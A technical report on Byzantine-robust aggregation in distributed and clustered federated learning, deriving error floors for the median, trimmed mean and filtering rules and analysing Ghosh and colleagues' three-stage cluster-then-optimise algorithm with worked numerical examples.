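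The √α here comes from the batching, not from heavy tails, since Chen and colleagues assume sub-exponential gradients. For a single Gaussian parameter with σ = 1 and 100 points per machine, ten attackers among 100 machines can move the median of 25 batch averages by 0.048, but the median of the 100 machine averages by only 0.014. Chen and colleagues suspected that the extra factor was not fundamental, and later floors proportional to α show that a better rule can avoid it for such gradients. Batching does allow a single machine to hold fewer points than the model has parameters, as long as each batch holds somewhat more.

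### Why coordinate-wise rules lose a factor of √d

The extra factor of √d in the floor of Yin and colleagues comes from summing the variance over all coordinates, but it is more than a difference in bookkeeping. Suppose each of the d coordinates independently has the rare-large-value distribution, and slightly fewer than a fraction α of the machines report a large value in any one coordinate. A trimmed mean with β = α discards all of these values, even when nobody attacks. It is then off by about σ√(α/n) in every coordinate, and the d errors combine to

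σ√(αd/n).

With α = 0.1, n = 100, d = 100 and σ = 1, that is about 0.32. The plain average would have been accurate because different machines have the large values in different coordinates and no direction has unusual variance.

Zhu and colleagues give σ√(αd/n) as the smallest error that the median, the trimmed mean and the geometric median can guarantee under bounded covariance. *Toward Exact Convergence in Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Learning* (2026), which studies networks without a server, uses the same rate for coordinate-wise rules and σ√(α/n) for filtering.

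The median can do worse than this rate unless skewness is also bounded. If each data point is 0 except for a 0.005 probability of taking a large value, about 61% of machines with 100 points hold only zeros. Even without attackers, the median of the machines' averages is then 0, while the true mean is 0.071.

### Filtering along high-variance directions

Coordinate-wise rules miss attackers who deviate slightly in every coordinate at once. Suppose the model has 400 parameters, the honest gradients' errors are independent with standard deviation 1 in each coordinate, and 10% of the machines are attackers who each report an error of exactly 1 in every coordinate. An error of 1 is ordinary in any single coordinate, and the attackers' error vector has length √400 = 20, about the same as an honest one. Yet the median moves by 0.14 in every coordinate, for a total error of 0.14 × 20 = 2.8.

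The attack is obvious along the direction in which all coordinates increase together. Honest machines scatter around 0 there with standard deviation 1, and every attacker is at 20. The variance in this direction is about 37, while in all others it is about 1. Filtering, which Zhu and colleagues take from work on robust statistics, uses this difference:

1. Give every machine the same weight.
2. Compute the weighted mean and covariance of the gradients, and find the direction with the largest variance.
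3. If that variance is below a threshold, return the weighted mean.
4. Otherwise, score each machine by its squared distance from the mean along that direction, multiply its weight by one minus its score divided by the highest score, and go back to step 2.

In the example, the mean along the suspicious direction is 2, so each attacker scores 18² = 324 and an honest machine scores about 5 on average. One pass reduces the attackers' weight to zero and the honest machines' weight by about 1.5%. The error in that direction falls from 2 to about 0.01, apart from sampling noise. The server must recompute the direction after each pass, because attackers can spread their attack over several directions.

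Cleverer attackers stay close enough to the honest machines to keep the variance under the threshold. To move the average by δ, a fraction α of the machines must send gradients about δ/α away from the rest, which adds about δ²/α to the variance. If the server accepts a variance of a few times σ²/n, the attackers can move the average by an amount of order σ√(α/n), which matches the lower bound. For Gaussian data with known covariance, the threshold can be much tighter, and Diakonikolas and colleagues obtain an error of order α with no factor of √d, but the covariance of honest gradients is rarely known that precisely.

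### The rates of Zhu and colleagues

With step size 1/L, the distance to the best model satisfies the same inequality as for the median, with a floor of 2e/λ, where the aggregation error e depends on the rule. Zhu and colleagues analyse filtering and a no-regret rule, which lowers weights more gradually than filtering does and caps the weight of any one machine. They also try a rule that trains a generative network to imitate the messages under a bound on its covariance. The error of this rule contains a term in (d/m)^(1/4), and in their experiments it was sensitive to its settings.

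The third column below uses α = 0.1, n = 100, m = 10,000 and d = 100, with all constants set to one. D is the diameter of the set of allowed models, and DL = 5 in the one row that shows the logarithm.

| Rule | Order of e, in units of σ | Example | Proved breakdown point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median, trimmed mean | √(αd/n + d²/(mn)) | 0.33 | 1/2 |
| No-regret | √(α/n + d²/(mn)) | 0.10 | 1/3 |
| Filtering | √(α/n + d²/(mn)) | 0.10 | 1/2 |
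| Filtering on group averages | √(α/n + d·log(1 + nmDL)/(mn)) | 0.05 | unknown |
| Lower bound | √(α/n + d/(mn)) | 0.033 | 1/2 |

Plain filtering removes d from the attackers' term but leaves d² in the sampling term. This is because the union bound over the grid of models makes log(1/failure probability) at each model about d times a logarithm, and the error bound for plain filtering multiplies this quantity by d. If the server first averages machines in random groups, as Chen and colleagues do, the quantity is added to d instead, and the sampling term matches the lower bound up to the logarithm.

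The theorem uses about 2αm groups, and attackers could corrupt almost half of them, but the no-regret version assumes that at most a tenth are corrupt. Meeting that assumption would take about 10αm groups, which changes the constants but not the order. Zhu and colleagues leave open whether one efficient rule can have both the optimal rate and the breakdown point of 1/2.

In their experiments on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing), 20 of 100 machines were attackers. Filtering and no-regret worked under every attack, whereas each older rule failed against at least one. The versions with group averages did worse than plain filtering, the reverse of their order in the table. Computing the covariance of the whole network took too much computation, so the server filtered blocks of 1,000 parameters separately. Attackers then cause a separate error in each block, and the bound on the combined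 error grows with the square root of the number of blocks, which brings back part of the factor that filtering was meant to remove.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

The filter above needs a threshold, and so an estimate of σ². Allouah, Guerraoui and Stephan (2025), in *Towards Trustworthy Federated Learning with Untrusted Participants*, remove that requirement. Their filter needs only an upper bound on the number of attackers. It keeps reducing weights until the total falls below m(1 − 2α) and returns the weighted mean from the pass with the smallest top variance. Let Γ² be the largest variance of the honest machines' gradients along any direction. The squared aggregation error is then at most νΓ², with

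ν = 6α(1 − α)/(1 − 2α)².

For α = 0.1 this is 0.84, while no rule can go below α/(1 − 2α) = 0.125, so the guaranteed error, measured as a distance, is within a factor of 2.6 of the best possible. For strongly convex losses, the expected loss gap falls to order νΓ²/λ, or √ν·Γ/λ as a distance, if the bound Γ holds at every model and single-point gradients have bounded length. When honest machines share one distribution and greatly outnumber the parameters, Γ is about σ/√n, and the floor is again of order √(α/n)/λ. This is the distance to the best model for the honest machines' data, so the sampling error √(d/(nm)) must be added.

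Gaucher and colleagues relax the condition on Γ so that it need only hold at the best model, provided the honest machines' second derivatives differ by an amount that is small compared with λ. They also prove that an accelerated method can use the same filter and keep a dimension-free floor, with a number of rounds proportional to √(L/λ) instead of L/λ.

The other obstacle is the server's computing time. The aggregation rule in *A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator* (Lee, Kolluri and colleagues, 2025) projects the gradients onto a few random directions before looking for the direction with the highest variance, and stops when that variance no longer changes. Its running time grows almost linearly with m and d. It was about 15 times as fast as earlier filtering at 1,000 parameters and more than 300 times as fast above 8,000. The proved guarantee requires α ≤ 1/12 and bounds the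 error by √20·(2/α + 2) standard deviations, which is at least 116 and grows as α shrinks. The bound has no factor of √d, but it does not give a floor that vanishes as α goes to zero.

Sparsity can also limit the effect of dimension. For classification with K classes and s relevant parameters, *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Sparse Softmax Regression* proves an error bound of order K^(5/2)·√(s·log(Kd)/(nm)) when α is about 1/√m. It uses the ordinary median and trimmed mean, but assumes sub-Gaussian inputs, whose tails are no heavier than a Gaussian's.

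For dense models with light-tailed gradients, the better bound depends on the number of parameters, d. The attackers' term is α√(d/n) for coordinate-wise rules and √(α/n) for the filters. Ignoring constants, the two are equal at d = 1/α. With 1% attackers, the term for the median and trimmed mean is smaller than the filters' below 100 parameters and ten times as large at 10,000 parameters.

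## Why the worst case puts every attacker in the smallest cluster

The floors so far assume that all honest machines need the same model, but they often need different ones. *Byzantine-Robust Clustered Federated Learning* (Tao, Yang and Kulkarni, 2023) gives the example of predicting the next word for users in countries with different languages. *Robust Federated Learning in a Heterogeneous Environment* (Ghosh, Hong and colleagues, 2019) mentions phone users who read news about politics, sports or fashion. Both papers study federated learning, in which the data stay on the machines, and both divide the honest machines into clusters that each get their own model. Attackers can then do more damage than their fraction of all machines suggests, because they can all join the same cluster.

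### Honest clusters and the attackers' choice

Suppose that αm of the m machines are attackers and the rest form k honest clusters. Every honest machine in cluster j holds n data points from the same distribution, and the best model for that cluster, w_j⋆, minimises the expected loss over that distribution. Let M_j be the number of honest machines in cluster j and p_j = M_j/m, so p_1 + … + p_k = 1 − α. Let p be the smallest p_j. The server has to find all k models without knowing which machine belongs to which cluster. In the setting of Tao and colleagues, the honest machines don't know their own cluster either.

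The server can only group machines by what they send. In the method of Tao and colleagues, each machine receives the k current models, picks the one with the lowest loss on its own data, and returns that model's number and a gradient. An attacker can return any number. In the method of Ghosh and colleagues, each machine fits a model to its own data and the server groups these models by distance, so an attacker can join a cluster by sending a model close to the others in it. Other grouping rules have the same weakness, because an attacker who knows the data can send exactly what an honest member of cluster j would send, and a rule that admits the honest member also admits the attacker.

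A guarantee for all k models must therefore allow for all αm attackers being in any one cluster. Tao and colleagues set their condition on α for the case where every attacker joins the smallest cluster. Random machine faults would spread over the clusters roughly in proportion to size, so the worst case needs attackers who coordinate, which the definition of a Byzantine machine allows. *Practical Poisoning Attacks with Limited Byzantine Clients in Clustered Federated Learning* (Vo, Ma and colleagues, 2025) reports successful attacks on clustered learning with very few attackers.

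### The attackers' share in each cluster

If all αm attackers join cluster j, and the server places every honest machine correctly, the attackers' share of that cluster is

α_j = αm/(p_j m + αm) = α/(α + p_j).

The share falls as p_j grows, so it is greatest in the smallest cluster.

In this example, ten of 200 machines are attackers, and the honest machines form clusters of 120, 50 and 20. Each machine holds n = 100 points, and the gradient of a single point has a standard deviation of 1. The table gives the two main parts of the trimmed mean's error floor, with all constants set to one. The attack term is the share of attackers divided by √n, and the sampling term is 1/√(n × number of honest machines). The first row treats all 190 honest machines as one group. Each later row covers one cluster and assumes that all ten attackers have joined it.

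| Honest machines | Attackers' share | Attack term | Sampling term | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 190 (one group) | 5.0% | 0.005 | 0.007 | 0.012 |
| 120 | 7.7% | 0.008 | 0.009 | 0.017 |
| 50 | 16.7% | 0.017 | 0.014 | 0.031 |
| 20 | 33.3% | 0.033 | 0.022 | 0.056 |

The sum for the smallest cluster is more than four times the sum for the single group. Part of the increase would occur without attackers, because 20 machines average out less noise than 190. But the attack term grows faster than the sampling term and is the larger of the two in the clusters of 50 and 20.

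The overall fraction α can be a poor measure of the danger. If 120 more honest machines join the largest cluster, α drops from 5% to 3.1%, but the ten attackers still make up a third of the smallest cluster. If the number of attackers also grows to 16, keeping α at 5%, their share of the smallest cluster rises to 44%.

The same problem affects the trimming level β. A server that sets β = 0.05, the overall fraction of attackers, drops only one or two numbers at each end in a cluster of 30, which leaves at least eight attackers in the average. Setting β = 1/3 would be enough for that cluster but would discard two thirds of the numbers in every cluster. If the server knows there are at most b attackers, it can instead set β to b divided by the size of each cluster. For b = 10, that gives 10/30 in the smallest cluster and 10/130 in the largest.

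### How many attackers the smallest cluster can withstand

An honest majority in the smallest cluster requires α/(α + p) < 1/2, which is the same as α < p. In the example, the cluster with 20 honest machines can withstand at most 19 attackers, however many honest machines the other clusters have.

With k clusters of equal size, p = (1 − α)/k, and the condition becomes

α < 1/(k + 1).

With one cluster, the limit on the share of attackers is the familiar one half. With equal clusters, it falls to a third for two, a fifth for four and a tenth for nine. The limit is lower for unequal clusters, because the smallest then has less than an equal share of the honest machines. If the 190 honest machines in the example formed three nearly equal clusters, they could tolerate 62 attackers instead of 19.

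Theorem 1 of Ghosh and colleagues assumes this same limit, that attackers make up less than half of every cluster. Other guarantees hold only for smaller shares. For the trimmed mean, Tao and colleagues require roughly 4α/p ≤ β, and since β must be below one half, the attackers must number less than an eighth of the smallest cluster. That allows only two attackers in the example.

Yin and colleagues' condition for the median, applied inside a single cluster, also becomes harder to meet as the cluster shrinks. The condition's terms must total no more than one half. With one parameter, L̂D = 5 and ten attackers, the square-root term alone is about 0.69 in the cluster with 20 honest machines, so the theorem gives no guarantee there, although two thirds of the machines are honest. In the largest cluster, with 120 honest machines, that term is 0.30. Adding the attackers' share and a skewness term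 for Gaussian derivatives brings the total to 0.46, so the theorem covers this cluster.

Once α reaches p, attackers can imitate a whole honest cluster, and the server can no longer promise one accurate model per cluster.

### A lower bound when the clusters are known

Better clustering cannot remove the attack term. Suppose someone tells the algorithm the true cluster of every honest machine and lists all the attackers as members of the smallest cluster, without marking them as attackers. The problem then splits into k separate ones. The other clusters' data don't help with the smallest, because their best models may lie anywhere. What remains is one group of (α + p)m machines with an attacker share of α/(α + p), and the lower bound of Yin and colleagues for a single group applies. For any algorithm there is thus a problem on which, with constant probability, the error in the smallest cluster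 is at least of order

α/((α + p)√n) + √(d/(n(α + p)m)).

An algorithm without the list can't do better, since an algorithm with the list could ignore it. When α < p, the sum α + p lies between p and 2p, so the bound is of the same order as α/(p√n) + √(d/(npm)).

The argument still holds when the clusters must be well separated. The single-group proof compares two possible best models that are only about 1/√n apart, and the other clusters' best models can be as far from both as the separation condition requires. The constant factor lost in moving from a random number of attackers to a fixed one is larger for 30 machines than for thousands, because the random number varies proportionally more.

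For one Gaussian parameter we can compute the unavoidable error more exactly. As in a single group, it equals the worst shift of the median when the cluster is large. With a attackers and M honest machines, that shift puts the median at the honest machines' quantile (M + a)/(2M) = 1/2 + a/(2M), so the error is

(σ/√n)·Φ⁻¹(1/2 + a/(2M)),

where Φ⁻¹ is the quantile function of the standard Gaussian. The error depends on a/M, the number of attackers per honest machine, which for the smallest cluster is α/p. For small ratios it is about 1.25·(σ/√n)·a/M. At a = M it is infinite, so the formula also contains the limit α < p.

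Here is the unavoidable error for a ratio that corresponds to 20 honest machines, again with n = 100 and σ = 1:

| Attackers per 20 honest machines | Unavoidable error |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.013 |
| 5 | 0.032 |
| 10 | 0.067 |
| 15 | 0.115 |
| 19 | 0.196 |

In a single group with 190 honest machines, the same ten attackers can force an error of only 0.0066, about a tenth of the 0.067 in this table. Their share of that group is less than seven times smaller than their share of the smallest cluster, so comparing shares alone underestimates the harm in the smallest cluster.

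A machine that averages only its own 100 points has a standard error of 0.1. With 14 or more attackers, the attack alone can cause a larger error. For a single parameter, members of the smallest cluster may therefore do better alone well before the attackers outnumber them. An honest machine can always work alone because it knows its own data are genuine, but the server does not know this. With d parameters, a lone machine's error grows to about √(d/n), so cooperation remains worthwhile with more attackers.

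Ghosh and colleagues judge their algorithm against the known-clusters case, which they call an oracle. For a fixed number of parameters, they find that the algorithm's error has the best possible dependence on n and on the cluster's size. The dependence on α is near optimal for two clusters with opposite centres, but with more clusters the server's clustering errors may make it worse. Replacing the trimmed mean with filtering improves the dependence on d, but the attack term then grows with the square root of the attackers' share.

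If gradients have bounded variance but may have heavy tails, the attack term is √(α/n) for a single group and √(α_j/n) inside a cluster. In the example, this is 0.022 for the single group and 0.058 for the smallest cluster. Heavy tails make both terms larger, but reduce the ratio between them from 6.7 to 2.6.

### Published lower bounds

The closest published result is in *Robust Mixture Learning when Outliers Overwhelm Small Groups* (Dmitriev, Buhai et al., 2024), which studies how to estimate the mean of every group in a mixture of k Gaussians. Group i has mean μ_i and weight w_i, and a fraction ε of the data are outliers from an arbitrary distribution. For well-separated groups that each weigh at least ε, the paper cites a lower bound of order ε/w_i on the error for group i, and its algorithm matches this bound up to logarithmic factors.

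We can compare this with the federated problem by treating each machine's average as one data point, with standard deviation 1/√n instead of 1. Replacing ε with α and w_i with p_j then turns the bound into α/(p_j√n), which is the attack term derived above. The mixture bound has no sampling term because the algorithm may use as many data points as it needs, whereas a federated cluster has only M_j machines.

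Dmitriev and colleagues also allow for honest points that end up in the wrong group. They measure the contamination of group i by

(ε + w_low²)/(w_i + ε + w_low²),

where w_low is a known lower bound on the weight of any group. With w_low = 0.1, the three clusters in the example have contaminations of 9.1%, 19.4% and 37.5%, compared with 7.7%, 16.7% and 33.3% under perfect clustering. The algorithm's errors in sorting the honest points thus add least to the largest group's contamination and most to the smallest's.

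Tao and colleagues listed a lower bound for the clustered federated problem as future work in 2023, and none seems to have appeared by December 2026. *EBS-CFL* (2025), which studies a later clustered method with defences against Byzantine machines, gives only an upper bound. In that bound, each round multiplies the distance by 1 − pλ/(8L), so a small cluster also slows convergence. With λ = 1, L = 4 and p = 0.1, this factor is 0.997.

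Tian, Li and Avella Medina (2026), in *Contaminated Multi-task Learning with Heterogeneity*, study a related problem in which every honest machine may need its own model. They limit how far the honest machines' gradients may lie from the average gradient, and prove lower bounds for both the shared model and each honest machine's own model. Their filtering method matches these bounds up to logarithmic factors in a broad range of cases. They say that nobody had previously given complete lower bounds for general losses with both attackers and differing honest machines.

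Such results do not settle the clustered case. Duan and Wang (2022), in *Adaptive and Robust Multi-Task Learning*, consider machines whose best models lie within a distance h of a common centre. Tian and colleagues quote the lower bound from an early version of that paper, for the worst error on any honest machine, as

√(d/(nm)) + min{h, √(d/n)} + α/√n,

up to logarithmic factors. When the clusters are far apart, h is large and the middle term is √(d/n), the error of a machine working alone. For one parameter and n = 100 that is 0.1. Yet in the example, the floor for the cluster of 20 is about 0.056 with all constants set to one, although a third of its machines are attackers. The two numbers do not conflict. The lower bound holds for the hardest arrangement within distance h, where no two machines need the same model, and clustering rules out that arrangement. The attack term in this bound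 is also only α/√n, because it doesn't describe attackers who concentrate on a small group whose members have only each other to learn from.

### How the worst placement depends on the error measure

So far the measure of an attack's success has been the error in the worst cluster. Another measure could favour a different attack. The following calculation is original to this report.

Suppose that αm attackers are split among the clusters, with a_j in cluster j, and that the error there is c·a_j/M_j, where M_j is the cluster's size and c is a constant. Each attacker who joins cluster j adds c/M_j to its error, so the largest error over all clusters is greatest when every attacker joins the smallest cluster. This placement also maximises the plain average over the k clusters, to which each attacker in cluster j adds c/(kM_j). If the average is instead weighted by cluster size, the weight cancels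 the M_j in the error, and each attacker adds the same amount whichever cluster it joins.

The proportional rule is an approximation, so the next table uses the exact formula for the median. It shows the effect of ten attackers on the three clusters in the example, without sampling noise. The last row spreads the attackers in proportion to cluster size, which would take fractions of a machine.

| Where the attackers go | Worst cluster | Average over clusters | Average over honest machines |
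|---|---|---|---|
| All in the cluster of 20 | 0.067 | 0.022 | 0.0071 |
| All in the cluster of 50 | 0.025 | 0.0084 | 0.0067 |
| All in the cluster of 120 | 0.010 | 0.0035 | 0.0066 |
| In proportion to size | 0.0066 | 0.0066 | 0.0066 |

Joining the smallest cluster is the worst attack in every column, but in the last column it is only about 8% worse than the others. This small gap exists because the median's error grows slightly faster than a_j/M_j. The attackers' choice of cluster mostly determines which honest machines are harmed, since the average harm per honest machine is about the same whether it falls on 20 machines or on all 190.

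The share α_j grows more slowly than a_j/M_j as attackers concentrate in one cluster. An error proportional to the share would therefore misleadingly make concentration in the smallest cluster the mildest of the four attacks on the average honest machine (0.0035, compared with 0.0050 for a proportional spread).

When the errors are squared before averaging, concentrating the attackers again does more damage than spreading them out, even with weights. The root mean squared error over honest machines is 0.022 when all ten attackers join the smallest cluster and 0.0066 when they spread out. In Duan and Wang's work, how the bound depends on the attackers also changes with the error measure. For Gaussian means, their bound on the worst error over the good machines contains α/√n, up to logarithms. Their bound on the mean squared error over all machines contains α/n, which becomes √(α/n) after taking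 the root. With α = 0.05 and n = 100, these terms are 0.005 and 0.022. The mean over all machines includes the outlying ones, and Tian and colleagues object that accuracy on those machines is not a meaningful goal. *Robust Multi-Task Learning for Principal Component Analysis* (2026), which looks for the main directions of variation in several related datasets, likewise proves separate lower bounds for the maximum and average errors.

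Some methods regroup the machines in every round, which lets attackers alternate between clusters but not hold two of them at their floors at once. In the earlier example with λ = 1, L = 4 and e = 0.05, the floor was 0.0625. If the attackers push a cluster's model only every second round, its distance from the best model alternates between 0.035 and 0.028, which averages half the floor. So although a bound may hold for every cluster, no single attack reaches it in all of them at once.

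Among published simulations, Ghosh and colleagues report the largest error over the clusters, while Tao and colleagues report the average. Each attacker in the second study chose the cluster whose model had the lowest loss on the attacker's own data, without coordinating with the others to target one cluster, and then sent a gradient computed at three times that model's parameters. Every setting had 38 honest machines per cluster, while the number of attackers rose from 4 with two clusters to 30 with fifteen. If all 30 had joined one cluster, they would have made up 44% of it, and the trimming level of 0.05 would have dropped only three values at each end.

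## Cluster first, then optimise: the three-stage algorithm

The lower bound for the smallest cluster holds even when the server knows which honest machines belong together, but usually the server has to work this out. The algorithm of Ghosh and colleagues groups the machines once, at the start, and then treats each group as a separate problem with a single best model.

### The three stages

1. Each machine finds the model that minimises the average loss on its own n data points and sends this local minimiser to the server. An attacker may send any vector.
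2. The server divides the m vectors into k clusters, using a rule that tolerates outliers.
3. Within each cluster, the server and the machines run gradient descent with the trimmed mean and step size 1/L.

The first two stages require one message per machine. A phone that can't store all its data can take one gradient step on each point as it arrives, then send the average of the resulting models. Ghosh and colleagues show that this average has the same order of accuracy in n as the exact minimiser.

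Ghosh and colleagues offer two rules for stage two, edge cutting and trimmed K-means, each with its own theorem. Stage three must be robust even when stage two places every honest machine correctly, because the attackers also end up in clusters.

### Edge cutting

With enough data, every honest machine's local minimiser lies close to the best model of its cluster. If the loss at each data point is λ-strongly convex and its gradient is never longer than G (the Lipschitz constant of the loss), then with high probability every honest minimiser is within a distance r of its target, where r² is of order

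G²L log m/(λ³n).

Two machines from the same cluster are then at most 2r apart, and two from different clusters are at least Δ − 2r apart, where Δ is the separation between the best models. If Δ exceeds 4r, the server can pick a threshold between these two distances and link every pair of machines closer than the threshold. The rule doesn't require the number of clusters as an input.

Ghosh and colleagues require n to be at least G²L log m/λ³. This bound leaves out the separation Δ, so it suits a Δ of order one. Solving Δ > 4r for n shows that halving Δ quadruples the data needed. Ghosh and colleagues call their requirement strict, because G² can grow in proportion to the number of parameters d and λ can be small. With G² = d = 100, L = 4 and 200 machines, each machine needs about 2,100 points if λ = 1 and 2.1 million if λ = 0.1.

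The posted paper refers to a section on edge cutting that it doesn't contain, and it doesn't prove that the grouping stays correct when attackers add points. The grouping can fail if the server treats every linked group as a cluster, as Ghosh and colleagues do to construct the true clusters in their Yahoo experiment. Suppose two clusters are 1 apart and the threshold is 0.3. Three attackers who report models at 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 along the line between them form a chain that merges the clusters. The server can prevent this by requiring all members of a cluster to be within the threshold of one another. It then never mixes two honest clusters, although attackers at the edge of a cluster may still split off some of its members.

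### Trimmed K-means

When n is small, honest minimisers scatter too widely for a threshold. Ordinary K-means, also called Lloyd's algorithm, copes with scatter by alternating between two steps: assign each point to the nearest centre, then move each centre to the mean of its points. One distant attacker can ruin the second step. Trimmed K-means replaces the mean and starts from a rough initial labelling:

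1. Put all points with the same label into one bucket.
2. In each bucket, compute the geometric median.
3. Draw a ball of radius Cσ√d around it, where σ is the scatter of the honest minimisers in each direction and C is a constant. The new centre is the mean of the points inside the ball.
4. Give every point the label of its nearest new centre, and return to step 1.

The radius grows with √d because a random error of size σ in each of d coordinates has a total length of about σ√d. The ball removes no points if none are far away, whereas the classical trimmed K-means of 1997, which *Robust Trimmed k-means* (2021) describes, always removes a fixed percentage of the points, choosing those farthest from their centres.

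In an example with a one-parameter model, five honest machines report −0.3, −0.1, 0.0, 0.1 and 0.3, and another five report 4.7, 4.9, 5.0, 5.1 and 5.3. One attacker reports 40. The initial labels swap the machines at 0.3 and 5.3 and put the attacker in the second bucket. The table shows the centres when the ball has radius 1.

| Rule | Round | Centre 1 | Centre 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary K-means | 1 | 1.0 | 10.0 |
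| Ordinary K-means | 2 | 2.5 | 40.0 |
| Trimmed K-means | 1 | −0.075 | 4.925 |
| Trimmed K-means | 2 | 0.0 | 5.0 |

Ordinary K-means puts the attacker in its own cluster and merges the two honest clusters. The trimmed version corrects both wrong labels after one round. The attacker stays in the second cluster, so the trimmed mean in stage three still has to limit its influence.

### What trimmed K-means needs

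The theory assumes that the honest minimisers are sub-Gaussian, which holds for linear regression with Gaussian noise. Ghosh and colleagues present the method as suitable when n is much smaller than d, but their formula for the regression minimiser inverts a d × d matrix, which is impossible with fewer than d points.

The server must also know k and σ, and the starting centres must be closer to the true ones than about half the separation. The separation must be at least a constant times σ√k. Attackers may make up at most a fraction c/√d of the points that survive trimming in each cluster, for some constant c, because an attacker inside the ball can be about σ√d from the true centre. A fraction a of them can therefore move the centre by up to about a·σ√d. With d = 10,000 parameters, the tolerable share is c/100.

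Ghosh and colleagues remove this dependence on d for two clusters with opposite centres by replacing the ball with the filtering rule for high-variance directions. Their result tolerates attackers on up to a sixteenth of the machines, but it assumes that the attackers draw their messages independently from a fixed distribution. This is a weaker attack model than the usual Byzantine one, which allows attackers to collude.

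The general theorem also requires many honest machines. Their number, times the square of the fraction in the smallest cluster, must be at least C₁k times the logarithm of their number, where k is the number of clusters. The proof uses C₁ = 16 in one place and C₁ ≥ 500 in another. Even with C₁ = 16, five equal clusters require nearly 20,000 honest machines.

### The error floors and the oracle

Let M_j be the number of honest machines in cluster j, and suppose that all αm attackers join it. Their share is then α̂_j = αm/(M_j + αm), the α/(α + p_j) of the previous section. Theorem 1 covers edge cutting followed by trimmed-mean descent. If α̂_j is below one half in every cluster, then after enough rounds, with high probability and up to constants and logarithms,

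‖ŵ_j − w_j⋆‖ ≤ α̂_j·d/√n + d/√(nM_j)

for every cluster. The hidden constant includes the factor 2/λ from the recursion for gradient descent.

Theorem 2 covers trimmed K-means. It has the same form, but a larger share replaces α̂_j:

α̃_j = (ϱM_j + αm)/(M_j + αm).

Here ϱ bounds the fraction of honest machines in the wrong cluster, taken over the worst cluster. Stage three treats a misplaced honest machine as another attacker. The value of α̃_j must also stay below one half.

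Edge cutting makes no mistakes with high probability, so Theorem 1 has the same floor as the oracle that knows every honest machine's cluster. Theorem 2 adds

(ϱM_j/(M_j + αm))·d/√n.

The next table shows α̃_j in the example with ten attackers and honest clusters of 120, 50 and 20 machines.

| Misclustered fraction ϱ | Cluster of 120 | Cluster of 50 | Cluster of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (oracle) | 7.7% | 16.7% | 33.3% |
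| 0.05 | 12.3% | 20.8% | 36.7% |
| 0.10 | 16.9% | 25.0% | 40.0% |
| 0.25 | 30.8% | 37.5% | 50.0% |

A misclustered fraction of 0.1 more than doubles the attack term in the largest cluster, where the attackers' share was small. The smallest cluster reaches the limit of one half at ϱ = 0.25. A few mistakes can cause this, because ϱ is relative to the cluster that receives the misplaced machines. If six of the 120 machines in the largest cluster land in the smallest, outsiders make up 16 of the 36 machines there, or 44%.

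The proved value of ϱ is much worse than this. For two clusters with opposite centres, ϱ is zero once the separation exceeds a constant times σ√(log m) and the server runs about 3 log m iterations. With more clusters, ϱ includes a term

√(5k log N/(γ²N)),

where N is the number of honest machines and γ is the smallest cluster's fraction of them. This term does not shrink as the clusters move apart. For five equal clusters and a million honest machines it is still 0.09, so the bound allows for misplaced machines even where a server could hardly make a mistake.

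The proof also counts every point outside the ball as misclustered, including distant attackers. If the ten attackers in the cluster of 20 all send far-off vectors, ϱ is at least 0.5 and α̃_j is at least 0.67, so Theorem 2 gives no guarantee. For the theorem to apply under this count, there must be fewer attackers than a third of the honest machines in the smallest cluster. This restriction comes from the proof, since discarding distant attackers does no harm.

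Both theorems also require strong convexity of the loss at each data point, whereas Yin and colleagues, who study a single group, require it only of the expected loss. The squared error at one data point is flat in every direction that leaves the prediction unchanged, so ordinary linear regression with more than one parameter fails the stricter condition. Ghosh and colleagues note that they can drop this condition if they bound the gap in loss instead of the distance.

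### Why stage three keeps the mistakes

Stage three never regroups the machines. A machine in the wrong cluster receives that cluster's model in every round and sends gradients that pull the model towards a different target. Further rounds reduce only the shrinking term of the bound. The misplaced machine also ends up with a model about Δ from the one it needs. Neither theorem counts this error, because both measure only how close each cluster's model is to its target.

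Some mistakes are unavoidable at this sample size. Suppose that 190 honest machines form two equal clusters 0.4 apart, and that the scatter of the minimisers is 1/√n. Even a server that knew both centres would misplace machines at these rates:

| Points per machine | Separation in units of σ | Chance of misplacing a machine | Expected mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 | 2.3% | 4.3 |
| 225 | 6 | 0.13% | 0.26 |
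| 400 | 8 | 0.003% | 0.006 |

The four machines misplaced at n = 100 have minimisers that happen to lie nearer the wrong centre. If the loss is equally curved in all directions, their data also fit the wrong model better, so regrouping them using the same data would not help. Their gradients resemble those of ordinary members at the edge of the cluster, so the trimmed mean may keep them.

Other clustering mistakes come from poor initialisation, from attackers who shift the centres, or from a chain of points that joins two clusters. A server could correct these after a few rounds of descent, when each model reflects the data of many machines. This is a reason to alternate between clustering and optimising, as Tao and colleagues do.

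A less demanding fix keeps the initial clustering but lets the server revise it. *An Improved Algorithm for Clustered Federated Learning* (2022), an early version of a paper by Vardhan, Ghosh and Mazumdar, first clusters the local models with a distance threshold, much like edge cutting. It then repeats three steps: run trimmed-mean descent in each cluster, reassign the machines using the improved models, and merge clusters that should be one. The starting clusters may include outsiders, provided that these make up fewer than half of the machines in each and that every true cluster has a representative.

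### The experiments of 2019

Ghosh and colleagues' synthetic experiment uses linear regression with 100 machines and five clusters. Each cluster's coefficients are random zeros and ones, while an attacker's data are generated from coefficients that are random zeros and threes. The clustering starts with 60% of the honest machines correctly labelled.

With 100 parameters and noise of standard deviation 3, the misclustered fraction falls quickly under trimmed K-means, while ordinary K-means settles at 0.4, no better than the initial labels. With noise of standard deviation 2, Ghosh and colleagues measure the largest distance over the clusters between the final model and the true one, divided by √d, over 20 trials. Three comparisons stand out:

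- Ordinary K-means in stage two gives an error at least 53% higher than trimmed K-means does. Put the other way, robust clustering cuts the error by at least 35%.
- With robust clustering in place, the trimmed mean in stage three beats the plain mean by at least 29%.
- Letting each machine take five gradient steps between rounds, and then taking the trimmed mean of the resulting models, is worse by orders of magnitude. Ghosh and colleagues attribute this to poor updates from individual machines.

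The attackers in this experiment are easy to spot because, with 100 parameters, two honest clusters are typically about 7 apart, while an attacker's coefficients are about 19 from those of any honest cluster. The attackers don't gather in the smallest cluster, so the experiment doesn't test the worst case assumed in α̂_j. The 60% start also favours the method, since a real server would have to obtain such labels.

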